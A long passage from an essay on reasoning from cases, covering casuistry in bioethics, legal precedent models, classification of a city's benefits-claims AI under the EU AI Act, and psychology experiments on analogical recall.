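Arras's main complaint is that cases alone do not establish which of their features matter. *Methods in Bioethics* gives the example of infants born with anencephaly, who lack most of the brain and die soon after birth. Supporters of taking their hearts for transplant compare the infants to brain-dead patients, from whom surgeons already take organs. Some opponents compare them to fetuses that cannot survive, on which the National Commission had ruled out research that would shorten life. Both lines of cases are well established. To choose between them, a casuist needs a view about death and about what we owe to the dying, which neither line of cases can supply.

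Defenders of casuistry have largely conceded this. In Jonsen's later work, principles help to identify the relevant features of a case, and cases in turn refine the principles. Tomlinson (1994), in *Casuistry in medical ethics*, concludes that the method achieves much less than its advocates suppose and shares some weaknesses with the principle-based methods it was supposed to replace. Arras would agree about the shared weaknesses, since ethicists who start from principles also have to weigh them against each other without an agreed scale. Casuistry is therefore no worse off than its rivals in this respect, but it is much less independent of them than Toulmin first claimed.

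A second objection, made by the philosopher Loretta Kopelman in 1994, is that bias can enter whenever someone describes, frames, selects or compares cases. Arras shows how by telling one story twice. In the short version, a drug user with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis insists on wandering around a hospital, and the staff ask whether they may lock him in his room. It looks like a conflict between one man's liberty and everyone else's health.

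In the long version, the staff had promised the patient a television and a telephone. Neither came, so he went looking for them. His room was very cold and the hospital was short of blankets. The nurses took away his clothes, and later a guard handcuffed his hands and feet to the bed. The doctor in charge of him, who was pregnant and afraid of infection, had never seen or spoken to him. The hospital then posted a guard at his door, at a cost of about $100,000 a year. It moved him to a warmer room with a television and a working phone only after a week. He remained a difficult patient, and later began pulling out his drips. But only the long version gives readers a reason to ask whether blankets and a telephone would have kept him in his room at the start.

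*Methods in Bioethics* recommends long case descriptions that include the views of everyone involved, such as nurses and social workers, rather than just the doctor's. This helps, but someone still has to decide when the description is complete. The problem is worse for users of AI incident libraries, since many of them start from a summary of a few hundred characters.

People may also agree about a paradigm case only because they share a prejudice. Casuists reply that a culture usually contains ideas its members can use to criticise it. When the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on homosexual conduct in 1986, Justice Blackmun dissented, reasoning from earlier cases on contraception, abortion and pornography in the home, and the Court reached the same conclusion 17 years later. Casuists add that principles don't prevent prejudice either, since philosophers who believed in equal respect for everyone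 failed for centuries to apply it to women. Both replies are sound, but Blackmun also relied on a strong principle of individual liberty. Without it, he might have drawn a different conclusion from the same cases, as the majority did.

*Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* argues that attention to cases is unlikely to produce consensus unless people already agree about what is worth protecting. That may be too pessimistic. Members of a New York State task force on surrogate parenting disagreed about the underlying theory, but they agreed that surrogacy contracts amounted to selling babies, and that was enough for them to make a recommendation.

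One last objection bears directly on new technology. *Methods in Bioethics* gives the example of a casuist who argues that public insurance should pay for heart transplants because it already pays for dialysis, open-heart surgery and long-term ventilation. The casuist never considers what other care the money would have bought, or whether a society wants to spend so much of its budget this way. By the same reasoning, a city could approve AI tools for one benefit after another, each much like the last, without ever deciding whether it wanted software involved in all of them.

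### Boards that follow their own past decisions

The trisomy case that guided Robert Johnson's doctors was a paradigm only within their unit. Research ethics boards, the committees that must approve studies on human subjects, also rely on cases of this kind. Laura Stark, a historian and sociologist who sat in on the meetings of American boards for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), calls them *local precedents*. When a new study resembled one the board had already reviewed, members used the earlier decision as a guide. This saved time and kept the board's decisions consistent. It also helps explain why boards with different histories can reach different decisions about the same study. A city that files its AI assessments and consults them later can expect the same effects. It will find it easy to stay consistent with its earlier decisions, but this will not show that those decisions were right.

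Engineers have a more public set of precedents. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers publishes opinions on cases that engineers submit, citing relevant parts of the society's code and the board's earlier opinions. Bruce McLaren built a program called SIROCCO that suggests code provisions and past cases that may be relevant to a new case. A user describes the events in a restricted language that records who did what and in what order. The program bases its suggestions on links the board has drawn between particular facts and particular provisions, and has no independent measure of relevance.

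In tests McLaren reported in 2003, SIROCCO predicted which provisions and cases would be relevant to a new problem better than a full-text search program did, and better than a version of SIROCCO without the board's links. This is good evidence that experts' past explanations help in finding relevant cases. The program did not decide whether anyone had acted wrongly. The tests measured how well it matched the experts' view of what was relevant, so they don't show whether an engineer who used it would make better decisions.

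### Judging acceptability and predicting harm

Casuistry is a method for deciding what people may do, while most of a risk assessment concerns what will happen. Nearly every real decision involves both. Robert Johnson's doctors could call further treatment futile only because they expected, on medical grounds, that it would fail. If that prognosis had been wrong, even the most careful comparison with the trisomy case would have led them to the wrong decision.

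Casuistry can help the city decide whether it may accept a risk, but it cannot establish how large the risk is. Suppose the benefits office handles 4,000 claims a year from people who write in languages that no caseworker reads. If the model misreads one in 200 of these badly enough to produce a wrongful refusal, and caseworkers catch half of the mistakes, ten people a year lose support they are entitled to. Officials might compare this with the errors they already tolerate from overworked staff, or with a past scandal that everyone agrees was intolerable, and conclude that ten is acceptable only if each person can get a quick appeal. The officer still needs trial runs and observation to find out how often the model makes these mistakes and what share of them caseworkers catch.

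In casuistry, a case qualifies as a paradigm largely because almost everyone condemns it, but in forecasting such agreement is at best indirect evidence of what will happen. The driverless bus in Toyooka would have hit the wall even if every official there had agreed that it was safe. Forecasters can, however, check their predictions against the result. Casuists can decide which features of a case are relevant only by appealing to values, but for forecasters this is partly a factual question about causes, which they can sometimes settle by rerunning the system.

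It is easy to slide from drawing a maxim from a case to drawing a general factual claim from it. Braunack-Mayer interviewed a doctor whose patient had lung cancer. A hospital had told the patient that she had a few months to live and had not given her another appointment, but two and a half years later she was still alive. The doctor took this as a reason never to tell patients how long they have, which is a sensible maxim to draw from one painful case. But the doctor also concluded that no physician can ever predict survival accurately. One failed forecast can't support that claim, and testing it would require comparing many forecasts with how long the patients lived.

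### Repositories of judged cases for AI

Some researchers want to use judged cases to guide AI systems themselves. Developers often train chatbots to follow a written list of principles, sometimes called a constitution, but these principles are as open to interpretation as those of medical ethics. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose adding a collection of cases, each pairing a question a user might ask with a judgment about which kinds of answer are appropriate. A system could then use the closest precedents to answer a new question.

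They began with legal advice, gathering 33 initial questions from online forums and other sources. One came from the owner of a mobile game company that collects and sells its players' data, who wanted to know what the company's legal strategy should be. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed five styles of answer, ranging from refusal to specific advice that cites laws, and named the facts that determined which style they preferred. These included, for the game company, whether children play the games and whether the advertisers also collect data. A language model then wrote variants of each question that differed in one such fact. In one variant the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data for themselves, and in a third they share it with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public would rate how appropriate each style of answer is to each variant, and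 could edit variants that make no sense.

This answers Arras's complaint about relevance better than most casuists have. The experts have to say which features matter, and because the variants change one feature at a time, the ratings should show whether the public agrees. If people rate specific legal advice the same whether or not children play the games, either that fact matters less than the experts thought or the public has missed its importance. It's impossible to tell which from the ratings alone, so the objection about shared bias remains.

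Feng and colleagues note that cases may make poor precedents if they are ambiguous or if people take no firm stance on them, and casuists would say the same of paradigms. But if the compilers leave such cases out, the repository will contain little that resembles the questions on which a chatbot most needs guidance.

Feng and colleagues describe a process and do not test whether a chatbot that uses the repository behaves better. There is some evidence that concrete cases help people write rules. For *PolicyCraft* (2025), Tzu-Sheng Kuo and colleagues built a system in which a group proposes policies and revises them by discussing and voting on cases. In two university courses, students who used it agreed more about their course policies, and supported them better, than students whose software did not prompt them to work with cases. Like the stories about the National Commission, this is evidence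 about agreement and doesn't show how well the policies worked once the courses adopted them.

Raters for the repository score, from 1 to 5, how likely it is that an answer could be considered harmful to them or to others who ask the same question. A high score is a good reason for a developer to look at the answer again. But it is of little use for estimating how often such answers hurt people, because the raters see only the question and the answer. Someone would have to ask the owner later what they did with the advice to find out whether it harmed the game company or its players.

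## How courts follow and distinguish precedents

Judges in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, have a stricter duty to follow past cases than casuists do. Judges may have to follow an earlier decision even if they think it was wrong.

In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Company* (1896), New York's highest court had to decide whether a steamboat was more like an inn or a train. A passenger on the night boat to Albany had locked his cabin, and a thief took $160 from his clothes. An innkeeper was liable for such a theft even when not at fault, but a railway was liable to a passenger robbed in a sleeping car only if its staff had been careless. The court treated the boat as a floating inn and made the company pay. It reasoned that travellers rent a cabin for the same purposes as a hotel room, and that nobody in an open berth on a train expects the security of a locked room.

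The *ratio decidendi*, or *ratio*, is the part of the court's reasoning on which the outcome depends. Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, describe it as a sequence of reasoning steps that determines the outcome. Judges also make remarks that the outcome does not depend on, and later courts may ignore these. It can be hard to say exactly what the ratio is. *Adams* could stand for the rule that steamboat companies are liable for thefts from locked cabins, or for the broader rule that anyone who rents a private room to a traveller is liable for thefts from it, which would also cover someone who lets a flat by the night.

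*Adams* was a *binding precedent* for lower courts in New York, which had to follow its ratio in any case it covered. In other states it was at most a *persuasive* analogy, which judges could adopt if they found the reasoning good. The court in *Adams* had *distinguished* the sleeping-car decisions, leaving them in force but declining to apply them because a locked cabin differed from an open berth in a way that mattered. *Overruling* a precedent ends its force, as the US Supreme Court did in 2003 with its 1986 decision upholding a ban on homosexual conduct. Lower courts can't overrule higher ones, so a trial judge who dislikes a binding precedent has to either find a relevant difference or follow it.

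### When a precedent binds

Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have tried to state exactly how much freedom a precedent leaves later courts. Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, a program that compared trade secret cases, in which one business accuses another of taking its confidential information. A later program, CATO, describes each case by its *factors*, typical patterns of fact that favour one side. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), CATO has thirteen factors for the plaintiff, who brings the claim, and thirteen for the defendant.

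Researchers have to define these factors precisely. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes between a trade secret that someone could have worked out by reverse engineering and one that the defendant actually worked out that way. Assessors need the same care with safeguards, because a caseworker who could read a claimant's original statement prevents a mistaken refusal only by reading it.

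The philosopher John Horty used factors to say when a precedent binds. His condition is a form of *a fortiori* reasoning: a side that won before must win again if its position is now at least as strong. Write F for the factors that favoured the winning side in the precedent and A for the factors against it, and write F′ and A′ for the factors for and against that same side in the new case. The precedent binds, in the version given in *When Precedents Clash* (2024), if

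F ⊆ F′ and A′ ⊆ A

The new case has every factor that supported the earlier outcome, and perhaps more. Any factors it has against that outcome were also present in the earlier case.

The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) uses *Yokana*, a trade-secret case with three factors, as an illustration. A former employee had brought the plaintiff's product information to a rival business, which favoured the plaintiff. The other two factors favoured the defendant, who won: the plaintiff had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and others could have reverse-engineered them. The table compares *Yokana* with two invented cases.

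| | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yokana* | employee brought information | disclosed to outsiders; reverse-engineerable | defendant won |
| Careless plaintiff | employee brought information | disclosed to outsiders; reverse-engineerable; no security measures | defendant must win |
| Careless plaintiff, knowing defendant | employee brought information; defendant knew it was confidential | disclosed to outsiders; reverse-engineerable; no security measures | court is free |

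The careless plaintiff has a weaker claim than the plaintiff in *Yokana*, so a court that found for this plaintiff would contradict the precedent. If the defendant also knew that the information was confidential, the court could distinguish *Yokana*, because the court there did not weigh that factor. This one new factor is enough, even though the new case shares every factor of *Yokana*. The court could still find for the defendant, but it would have to decide for itself how much the knowledge matters.

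HYPO could also generate the arguments lawyers would make when no precedent settles the matter. One side cites a case, the other distinguishes it or cites a counterexample, and the first side replies. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, an Alabama restaurant owner accused the whiskey company of taking his recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The distillery could cite *Yokana*, since a good bartender could have worked out the recipe. Mason could reply that he had guarded his recipe and the distillery knew it was confidential, whereas the plaintiff in *Yokana* had shared its information with outsiders. A jury found for Mason and awarded him one dollar in damages.

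Horty's condition counts every factor on the winning side, which lawyers call the *result model* of precedent. Courts often rely on fewer factors. Suppose the court in *Yokana* had held that disclosure to outsiders was enough to defeat the claim. A later defendant could then rely on the case without showing that anyone could reverse-engineer the product. The *reason model* allows for this by requiring only the factors in the court's stated reason, so each precedent binds courts in more cases. A later court can partly reverse this effect by reading the earlier reason narrowly.

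Precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one plaintiff wins, and a second plaintiff, with more factors in favour and fewer against, loses. A third case can then fall under both decisions, so that one requires a verdict for the plaintiff and the other for the defendant. Judges can often resolve such a conflict by following the higher court or the more recent decision. A city whose review board has put similar AI tools in different tiers can't do this unless it has decided in advance which of its decisions prevail.

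### Classifying the claims model under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and Annex III of the Act lists many of the uses that count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, give examples of systems that fall inside and outside these uses. The examples are short descriptions, and nobody has litigated them, but most come with a classification and a reason, so a reader can use them much as a lawyer uses decided cases.

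Two of the examples concern applications for public benefits. One system looks for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some applications for a case handler to investigate, and the Commission classifies it as high-risk. The other only recommends which office or official should assess an application, and the Commission puts it outside the high-risk use. Both handle the same kind of application for the same kind of authority, and both leave the decision to a person. They differ in that flagging involves a judgment about the application itself, which can lead to delay, suspension or refusal, while routing only affects who will make that judgment.

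The Commission similarly distinguishes between two chatbots that help case handlers. A chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular applicant's claim is high-risk, because its answers influence the decision. One that looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the case handler reviews the information.

The description "fraud detection" would not have been enough to classify the flagging system. Legislators excluded software that looks for financial fraud in loan applications from the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring, but wrote no such exception for public benefits. Both kinds of software may examine forged bank statements in almost the same way, but a provider has to follow the Act's text whether or not the risks differ.

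If the city were in the EU, its claims model would very probably be high-risk. Rent support is a housing benefit, which the Commission counts as an essential benefit. Sorting claims into "pay", "ask for more evidence" and "probably refuse" evaluates eligibility, even if the vendor calls it routing. The Commission's closest example is a system that determines whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and how much, and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The Commission considers that system high-risk because it evaluates eligibility and recommends an outcome. The claims model does both and also drafts the letter.

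The vendor's lawyer could object under the result model that the claims model does not calculate how long payments should last, but this objection fails under the reason model because the payment period is not part of the Commission's reason.

In the Commission's view, human involvement can't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, so the vendor's likely argument that a caseworker signs every letter isn't enough. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but a specific recommendation on a claim goes beyond preparation. The exemption also excludes systems that *profile* people, for instance by using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, which the claims model probably does. Selling the sorter and the letter-writer as separate modules wouldn't change the classification, because the Commission treats modules whose joint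 output materially influences a decision as one system.

A version without the queues and draft letters might qualify for the exemption. The closest examples would be the Commission's exemptions for software that translates benefit applications and software that summarises medical reports for a case handler who must review the relevant information before deciding. But a caseworker who can't read the claimant's language can't check a summary against the original, so the benefits office would have trouble meeting the review condition.

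These classifications are persuasive at most. The European Commission says the guidelines are not binding, the examples are not exhaustive, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers classify their own systems under the supervision of national authorities. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects those authorities to follow the Commission's approach, so a vendor that departs from a closely matching example should have a good reason.

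The guidelines are also still a draft, and the consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, a law firm's briefing. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reviewed recent developments on 24 November and mentioned no final version. The duties for systems on the Annex III list apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated this October. An officer who relies on an example from the draft now should check later that the final version keeps it.

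### Is analogy a form of reasoning?

Comparing the claims model with the Commission's examples seems to be reasoning by analogy, which the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin deny is a form of reasoning at all. In *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008), they argue that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. The steamboat rented out rooms like an inn and carried passengers along a route like a train, and comparing the facts can't show which similarity matters. A judge who already has a rule, such as "anyone who rents out a lockable room is liable for thefts from it", can deduce the answer without mentioning inns, while a judge without a rule is relying on intuition, even if the judgment cites many cases.

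Scott Brewer agrees that the judge needs a rule but thinks the cases help the judge find it. In "Exemplary Reasoning" (1996), he describes a judge who looks at decided cases, guesses a rule that would sort them, and tests the guess against the reasons that might justify it. In the steamboat case, the judge might begin with "anyone who carries travellers overnight answers for thefts". The sleeping-car decisions contradict this, so the judge adds "from a lockable private room" and asks whether a lock is a good reason to treat two carriers differently. Once the rule seems sound, the judge applies it by deduction. Alexander and Sherwin could call the initial guess an intuition, but on Brewer's account it has to pass a test before the judge relies on it.

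Cass Sunstein values analogy because it lets judges decide cases without settling their disagreements about theory. Some judges think the purpose of liability is to deter carelessness, and others think it is to spread losses. "On Analogical Reasoning" (1993) argues that they can still agree that a boat with cabins is like an inn. Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized". He accepts that they need some principle, but only a modest one. Like the National Commission's agreements on research ethics, they may not hold in the next case.

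Lloyd Weinreb rejects the demand for a rule altogether. In *Legal Reason* (2005), which discusses the steamboat case at length, he argues that people recognise relevant similarities through experience and knowledge of the subject, in law as in ordinary life. They would still need this ability if they had a rule, because someone has to recognise that the facts fall under it. A rule about a "lockable room", for example, does not settle whether a curtained compartment with a latch counts, and a further rule about latches would raise more questions of the same kind.

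Horty's model lets a court check whether a precedent binds it without stating any general rule. This may not settle the dispute, because someone first has to choose the factors and decide which side each one favours. Rotolo and colleagues note that it can be unrealistic to assume that every feature has a known direction. In the benefits office, a caseworker's signature would normally count as a factor against harm. If caseworkers sign without reading, it may count the other way, because managers who see a signature will assume that somebody has checked the claim. Alexander and Sherwin would ask how the assessor knows which side the signature favours.

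An assessor can answer that question better than a judge can. The city can give caseworkers some claims with known errors and count how many they catch, but no experiment would show whether a steamboat is an inn. An officer who senses that the claims model resembles the mistranslated greeting should try to write down why, as Brewer's account suggests, because a written reason gives the staff something to test. Even an unexplained hunch can justify a trial run, and the result will be just as informative whatever prompted it.

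### How the case at hand distorts the rule

Courts often make rules for later cases while deciding the one before them. Frederick Schauer argues in "Do Cases Make Bad Law?" (2006) that the concrete facts of a case often lead judges to make worse rules. Lawyers have traditionally thought that the facts help, because they let a judge see what a rule does to real people. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes complained in 1904 that great cases make bad law because their immediate interest distorts judgment, and Schauer extends the complaint to ordinary cases. The judge sees only one of the many disputes the rule will govern. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how common something is when examples come easily to mind. Schauer expects judges to overestimate how typical the present dispute is for the same reason, and so to write a rule that suits it but fits many others badly.

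Later courts sometimes narrow a bad rule by distinguishing it. But each later court has its own vivid dispute in front of it, and people may live under a bad rule for years before anyone challenges it. Schauer's argument rests mainly on general findings about human judgment, so it gives a reason to expect the distortion but doesn't measure its size.

A city can make the same mistake after one bad incident. Suppose a mistranslated statement leads to a wrongful refusal, and the city responds by requiring a certified human translation of every foreign-language document. Most of the office's foreign-language claims might contain only payslips and leases, which the model handles well. The rule would delay thousands of rent payments to prevent mistranslations that occur mainly in personal statements. Before adopting the rule, the officer could check how it would have affected each of fifty recent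 claims drawn at random.

The Commission was less exposed to this distortion because it wrote many examples together and asked for comments on them. But invented examples have no real parties or outcomes, so their writers can easily leave out a detail that matters. The example about translating benefit applications, for instance, does not specify whether anyone in the office can read the original.

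### Authority and evidence

In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), the inventor of a toy that shot foam string like Spider-Man's webs asked the US Supreme Court to overrule a decision from 1964. That decision barred patent holders from collecting royalties for use after a patent expired, and many economists thought it mistaken. The majority kept it, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "respecting *stare decisis* means sticking to some wrong decisions". *Stare decisis* is the doctrine that courts should stand by their earlier decisions.

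Courts have good reasons to follow precedent. People sign contracts in reliance on the law as it stands, it seems unfair to treat similar litigants differently, and courts would never finish their work if they reopened every question. These reasons apply even when the earlier decision was a mistake, which is what lawyers mean when they say a precedent has *authority*. In later work, Schauer uses this point to separate precedent from analogy. A lawyer picks an analogy because it helps, while a court may have to follow a precedent it would rather avoid.

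A source case in a risk assessment has no such authority. The mistranslated greeting matters to the benefits office only as evidence of what could happen there. If investigators discovered that the police had arrested the man for an unrelated reason, the officer should stop relying on the case immediately, and nobody would need to overrule it first.

An assessor who treats an earlier finding as binding, rather than as evidence, may preserve an old mistake. Suppose a review board once found that caseworkers catch nearly all of a model's errors, based on a trial in which the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching. A later board that follows this finding for the sake of consistency will approve the next system on a false assumption. When courts keep following a mistaken rule, the rule at least becomes settled law that people can rely on, but repeating a mistaken finding about caseworkers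 does not make them more careful.

Distinguishing also works differently in risk assessment than in court. When a lawyer distinguishes an unfavourable precedent, the court is free to rule for the client. The vendor can easily distinguish the arrest because no police are involved, caseworkers have more time, and translation software has improved. These differences weaken the warning, but they don't show that the office is safe. The officer can also disagree with an earlier assessment without finding a relevant difference, if there is better data about the same system.

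Even the a fortiori model can mislead when used to predict what will happen. Under Horty's condition, adding a factor in favour of one side never weakens that side's position, but safeguards do not always work that way. A second reviewer should make a wrongful refusal less likely, but if each reviewer expects the other to read the file, two may catch fewer mistakes than one. An office with all of its neighbour's safeguards and one more may therefore be less safe than its neighbour.

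Some earlier decisions do bind an assessor. If the Court of Justice held that systems like the claims model are high-risk, a city in the EU could not treat its own as low-risk because the trials had gone well. A city can also commit itself to putting similar tools in the same review tier, which is fair to vendors and makes its decisions easier to predict. Such decisions determine which duties apply, but they don't always settle how large the risk is. The Commission exempts the translation of benefit applications because it does not regard translation as decisive for eligibility. But in an office where nobody reads the claimant's language, one mistranslated sentence about a lost job could decide the claim. A vendor selling only a translation tool might be right to classify it as exempt, but the officer would still need to test it on old claims before letting caseworkers rely on it.

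## Surface similarity and structural similarity

Every method described so far requires someone to think of an earlier case. Since around 1980, psychologists have tested which earlier cases people recall when they face a new problem. Many experiments suggest that people recall cases that superficially resemble the new one and miss cases that have the same underlying structure.

The best-known test uses a medical puzzle. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy flesh around it, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different sides, so that they are strong only where they meet. About 10 per cent of people think of this unaided. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people first read a story in which soldiers converge on a fort from several directions,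 and about 30 per cent of them solved the puzzle. When the experimenters mentioned that the story might help, about 75 per cent did. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) points out that most readers must have remembered the story but did not think to use it. A risk officer assessing a new system is rarely told that a particular precedent might help.

### Objects, relations and causes

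Gentner's *structure-mapping theory* describes what the readers had to notice. It distinguishes *objects* with attributes, such as soldiers and a fort, from *first-order relations* between objects, such as soldiers attacking a fort. *Higher-order relations* connect relations to one another, as when the general divides the army *because* it cannot all take one road. To draw an analogy, a person pairs each object in one situation with a single object in the other, so that the same relations hold in both. The soldiers correspond to the rays and the fort to the tumour, although soldiers do not resemble rays.

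A source case can have surface similarity, structural similarity or both. *Surface similarity* is likeness in objects, settings and perhaps a few isolated events. *Structural similarity* is likeness in the relations between the parts, above all in what causes what. Gentner and her co-authors give three comparisons with water. Milk is like water in most respects. Heat has only structural similarity to water, since it flows from hot to cold much as water flows downhill. A glass tabletop that gleams like water has only surface similarity to it.

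People prefer to match whole systems of relations linked by a higher-order relation, a preference Gentner calls *systematicity*. This preference also affects which conclusions they carry over from one situation to the other. When Clement and Gentner gave participants analogies that allowed two predictions, participants chose the prediction connected to the system that both situations shared.

Assessors have good reason to do the same. Suppose that in one office caseworkers stop checking letters because the model rarely makes mistakes, while in another the model makes many mistakes because caseworkers stopped reporting them to the vendor. Both offices have inattentive caseworkers, and in both, inattention is causally linked to the model's accuracy. But the link runs in opposite directions, so a remedy that worked in one office could easily fail in the other.

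### The hawk and the hunter

The 1993 experiments tested whether the kind of similarity that helps people recall a case also makes it useful. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla offers him some of hers, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

Thirty students at MIT read 32 short stories, 18 of which were used in the test. About a week later they read 18 new stories and wrote down any old story that each one brought to mind. Some new stories were *surface matches*, with similar characters and events but a different causal plot. Others were *analogies*, with different characters but the same events and plot. Students recalled the matching old story for 78 per cent of the surface matches and 44 per cent of the analogies. They then rated how sound each pairing was, meaning how well someone could use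 one story to predict the other. On a five-point scale they gave the analogies 4.40 and the surface matches 2.80, so they had more often recalled the kind of match they considered weaker.

The rating instructions had warned against superficial resemblances, which may have pushed the students towards this answer. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the warning and had separate groups of students do the recalling and the rating. They also added stories that matched in every respect. The table describes the four versions of Karla's story, which all share its basic events, an attack and a gift or sale to the attacker.

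| New story | Characters | Causal plot | Old story recalled | Soundness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sportsman misses an eagle, she gives him feathers, and he promises to leave eagles alone | similar | same | 56% | 4.41 |
| A country's missiles miss its neighbour, the neighbour sells it computers, and it promises peace | different | same | 12% | 4.16 |
| An eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise, and he shoots her anyway | similar | different | 53% | 2.70 |
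| A country sells its neighbour a computer in return for a promise, and the neighbour attacks anyway | different | different | 9% | 2.58 |

Similar characters made recall about five times as likely, whereas a shared plot made almost no difference. The pattern was reversed for soundness. In a third experiment, stories that shared only objects with the original led people to recall it 17 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for analogies. In a fourth, people could pick out the structurally better match when they were shown the choices, so they had not simply forgotten the plots.

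Gentner and her co-authors explain this with a two-stage model of memory. Comparing the structure of a new situation with everything a person remembers would take far too much work, so the model starts with a crude check for shared content and makes a careful structural comparison only with the few memories that pass. A useful analogy may never reach the second stage if its subject matter is different.

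Surface similarity is often a good guide to precedents in ordinary life, because things that look alike tend to behave alike. Someone who recalls an earlier pandemic because it also involved a virus and crowded hospitals has probably found a good precedent. Surface similarity is less reliable for AI deployments. The same language model may write advertisements in one deployment and sort rent claims in another, and its mistakes will have quite different causes and victims. An old administrative failure can also recur with new software, even though the two cases look different.

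People sometimes misjudge how well two cases match, even when they can see both. Reed found in 1987 that students choosing a worked mathematics problem to help them solve another sometimes preferred one with a similar story but different mathematics, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognise the better match. In a study by Ross, people learned principles of probability through stories. A familiar story line in a test problem helped them if they had learned the right principle through that story, and hurt them if they had learned a wrong one.

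### Does memory work this way outside the laboratory?

Some psychologists think these experiments underestimate people's ability to recall structurally similar cases. Participants have less reason to think hard about a hawk in a booklet of 32 stories than about events in their own lives. In 2000, Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar asked participants to imagine that an organisation had hired them to argue for or against a political strategy. Most of the analogies they produced came from outside politics and economics, so they were not limited to superficially similar cases.

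Critics replied that the participants may have invented some of these analogies instead of remembering them. Trench and Minervino therefore used films that their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Gentner reports that 70 per cent of participants used the film in their argument when the new scenario resembled it on the surface, and 30 per cent when it did not. The film was structurally similar to the scenario in both conditions, so the gap measures how much surface similarity helps people find a good analogy, not whether they would prefer a bad one.

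Another criticism is that the story of the betrayed eagle, which was supposed to resemble Karla's only on the surface, also shares much of its plot. Both birds give away feathers to stop an attack, and the stories differ mainly in the outcome. Raynal, Clément and Sander wrote stories without this overlap for *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?* (2020). In one, a pizza seller finds a rival parked nearby and gives him generous advice about his dough, and the rival is so touched that he moves away. Its structural match was about two girls attracted to the same boy, and its surface match was about two pizza sellers who later put on German costume and sold sausages. Participants recalled the structural matches around 80 per cent of the time, nearly four times as often as the surface matches.

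Trench, Tavernini and colleagues (2020), in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, objected that those surface matches were too weak, since they shared only a few objects with the new story. They wrote stories in which the number of shared surface elements matched the number of shared structural ones, and ran two experiments with 60 students each. Surface matches that shared both objects and events beat analogies by 96 per cent to 53 per cent, and by 97 to 28 when the analogies were more remote. Surface matches that shared only objects did not beat them. The result evidently depends a good deal on how much surface similarity the experimenter includes.

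Another possible flaw in the pizza experiments was that participants had read so few stories that they could have gone through them one by one. *Structural vs. Superficial Similarity During Unprompted Analogical Retrieval* (Minervino and Trench, 2022) again used memories that people already had. The new story was about geologists who recreate the quakes of one of Saturn's moons in the Arizona desert and hope to show them to visitors. A safety official has doubts, the shaking spreads beyond the site during an inspection, and the project ends. The story has the same structure as *Jurassic Park*, but its surface details resemble *San Andreas*, a film about a rescue firefighter who flies a helicopter through an earthquake. Of 50 people who knew both plots well, 52 per cent thought of *San Andreas* and 14 per cent of *Jurassic Park*. In a similar test with two recent news events in Argentina,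 38.5 per cent thought of the surface match and 5.8 per cent of the structural one.

Raynal, Clément and Sander answered that few people already have a concept of "recreating a dangerous natural phenomenon", so they had no such concept to remind them of *Jurassic Park*. *The role of surface and structural similarities in the retrieval of realistic perceptual events* (2024) used more familiar ideas, showing 129 people short video clips of everyday scenes. In one clip, a guest at a birthday party finds a hair on her cake, passes the slice to someone else and takes the last clean piece. A new clip was more likely to remind viewers of an earlier one with the same trick than of one with the same setting.

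*Bridging the “retrieval gap”* (Raynal, Clément and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on this side, because its participants drew on their own lives. In one experiment, 133 students read sentences about familiar social situations, such as hiding one's dislike of a sweater received as a gift, and reported any memories that came to mind. Of 502 memories, 319 matched the sentence in both structure and setting, and only 59 in structure alone. In the next experiment, the researchers moved the same situations to less usual settings, so that the unwanted gift was a pen for university. Of 311 memories, 211 shared only the structure and 16 shared only the setting. As the researchers acknowledge, their sentences were short and contained few surface details, and students may have had few memories about knitting or boat trips.

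In their 2025 review, *ADAPTER*, Raynal and Sander argue that people recall by structure when they already have a familiar category for the situation, such as "making up an excuse", and by surface when they don't. The review covers around a hundred studies, according to the University of Geneva's announcement, *Content or form?* (AlphaGalileo). It is premature to treat this explanation as the end of the debate, as the announcement does. In *Accessing distant analogues over surface matches* (2025), Trench, Tavernini and Minervino again found that people recalled analogies less often than surface matches that shared both objects and events, and only about as often as those that shared objects alone.

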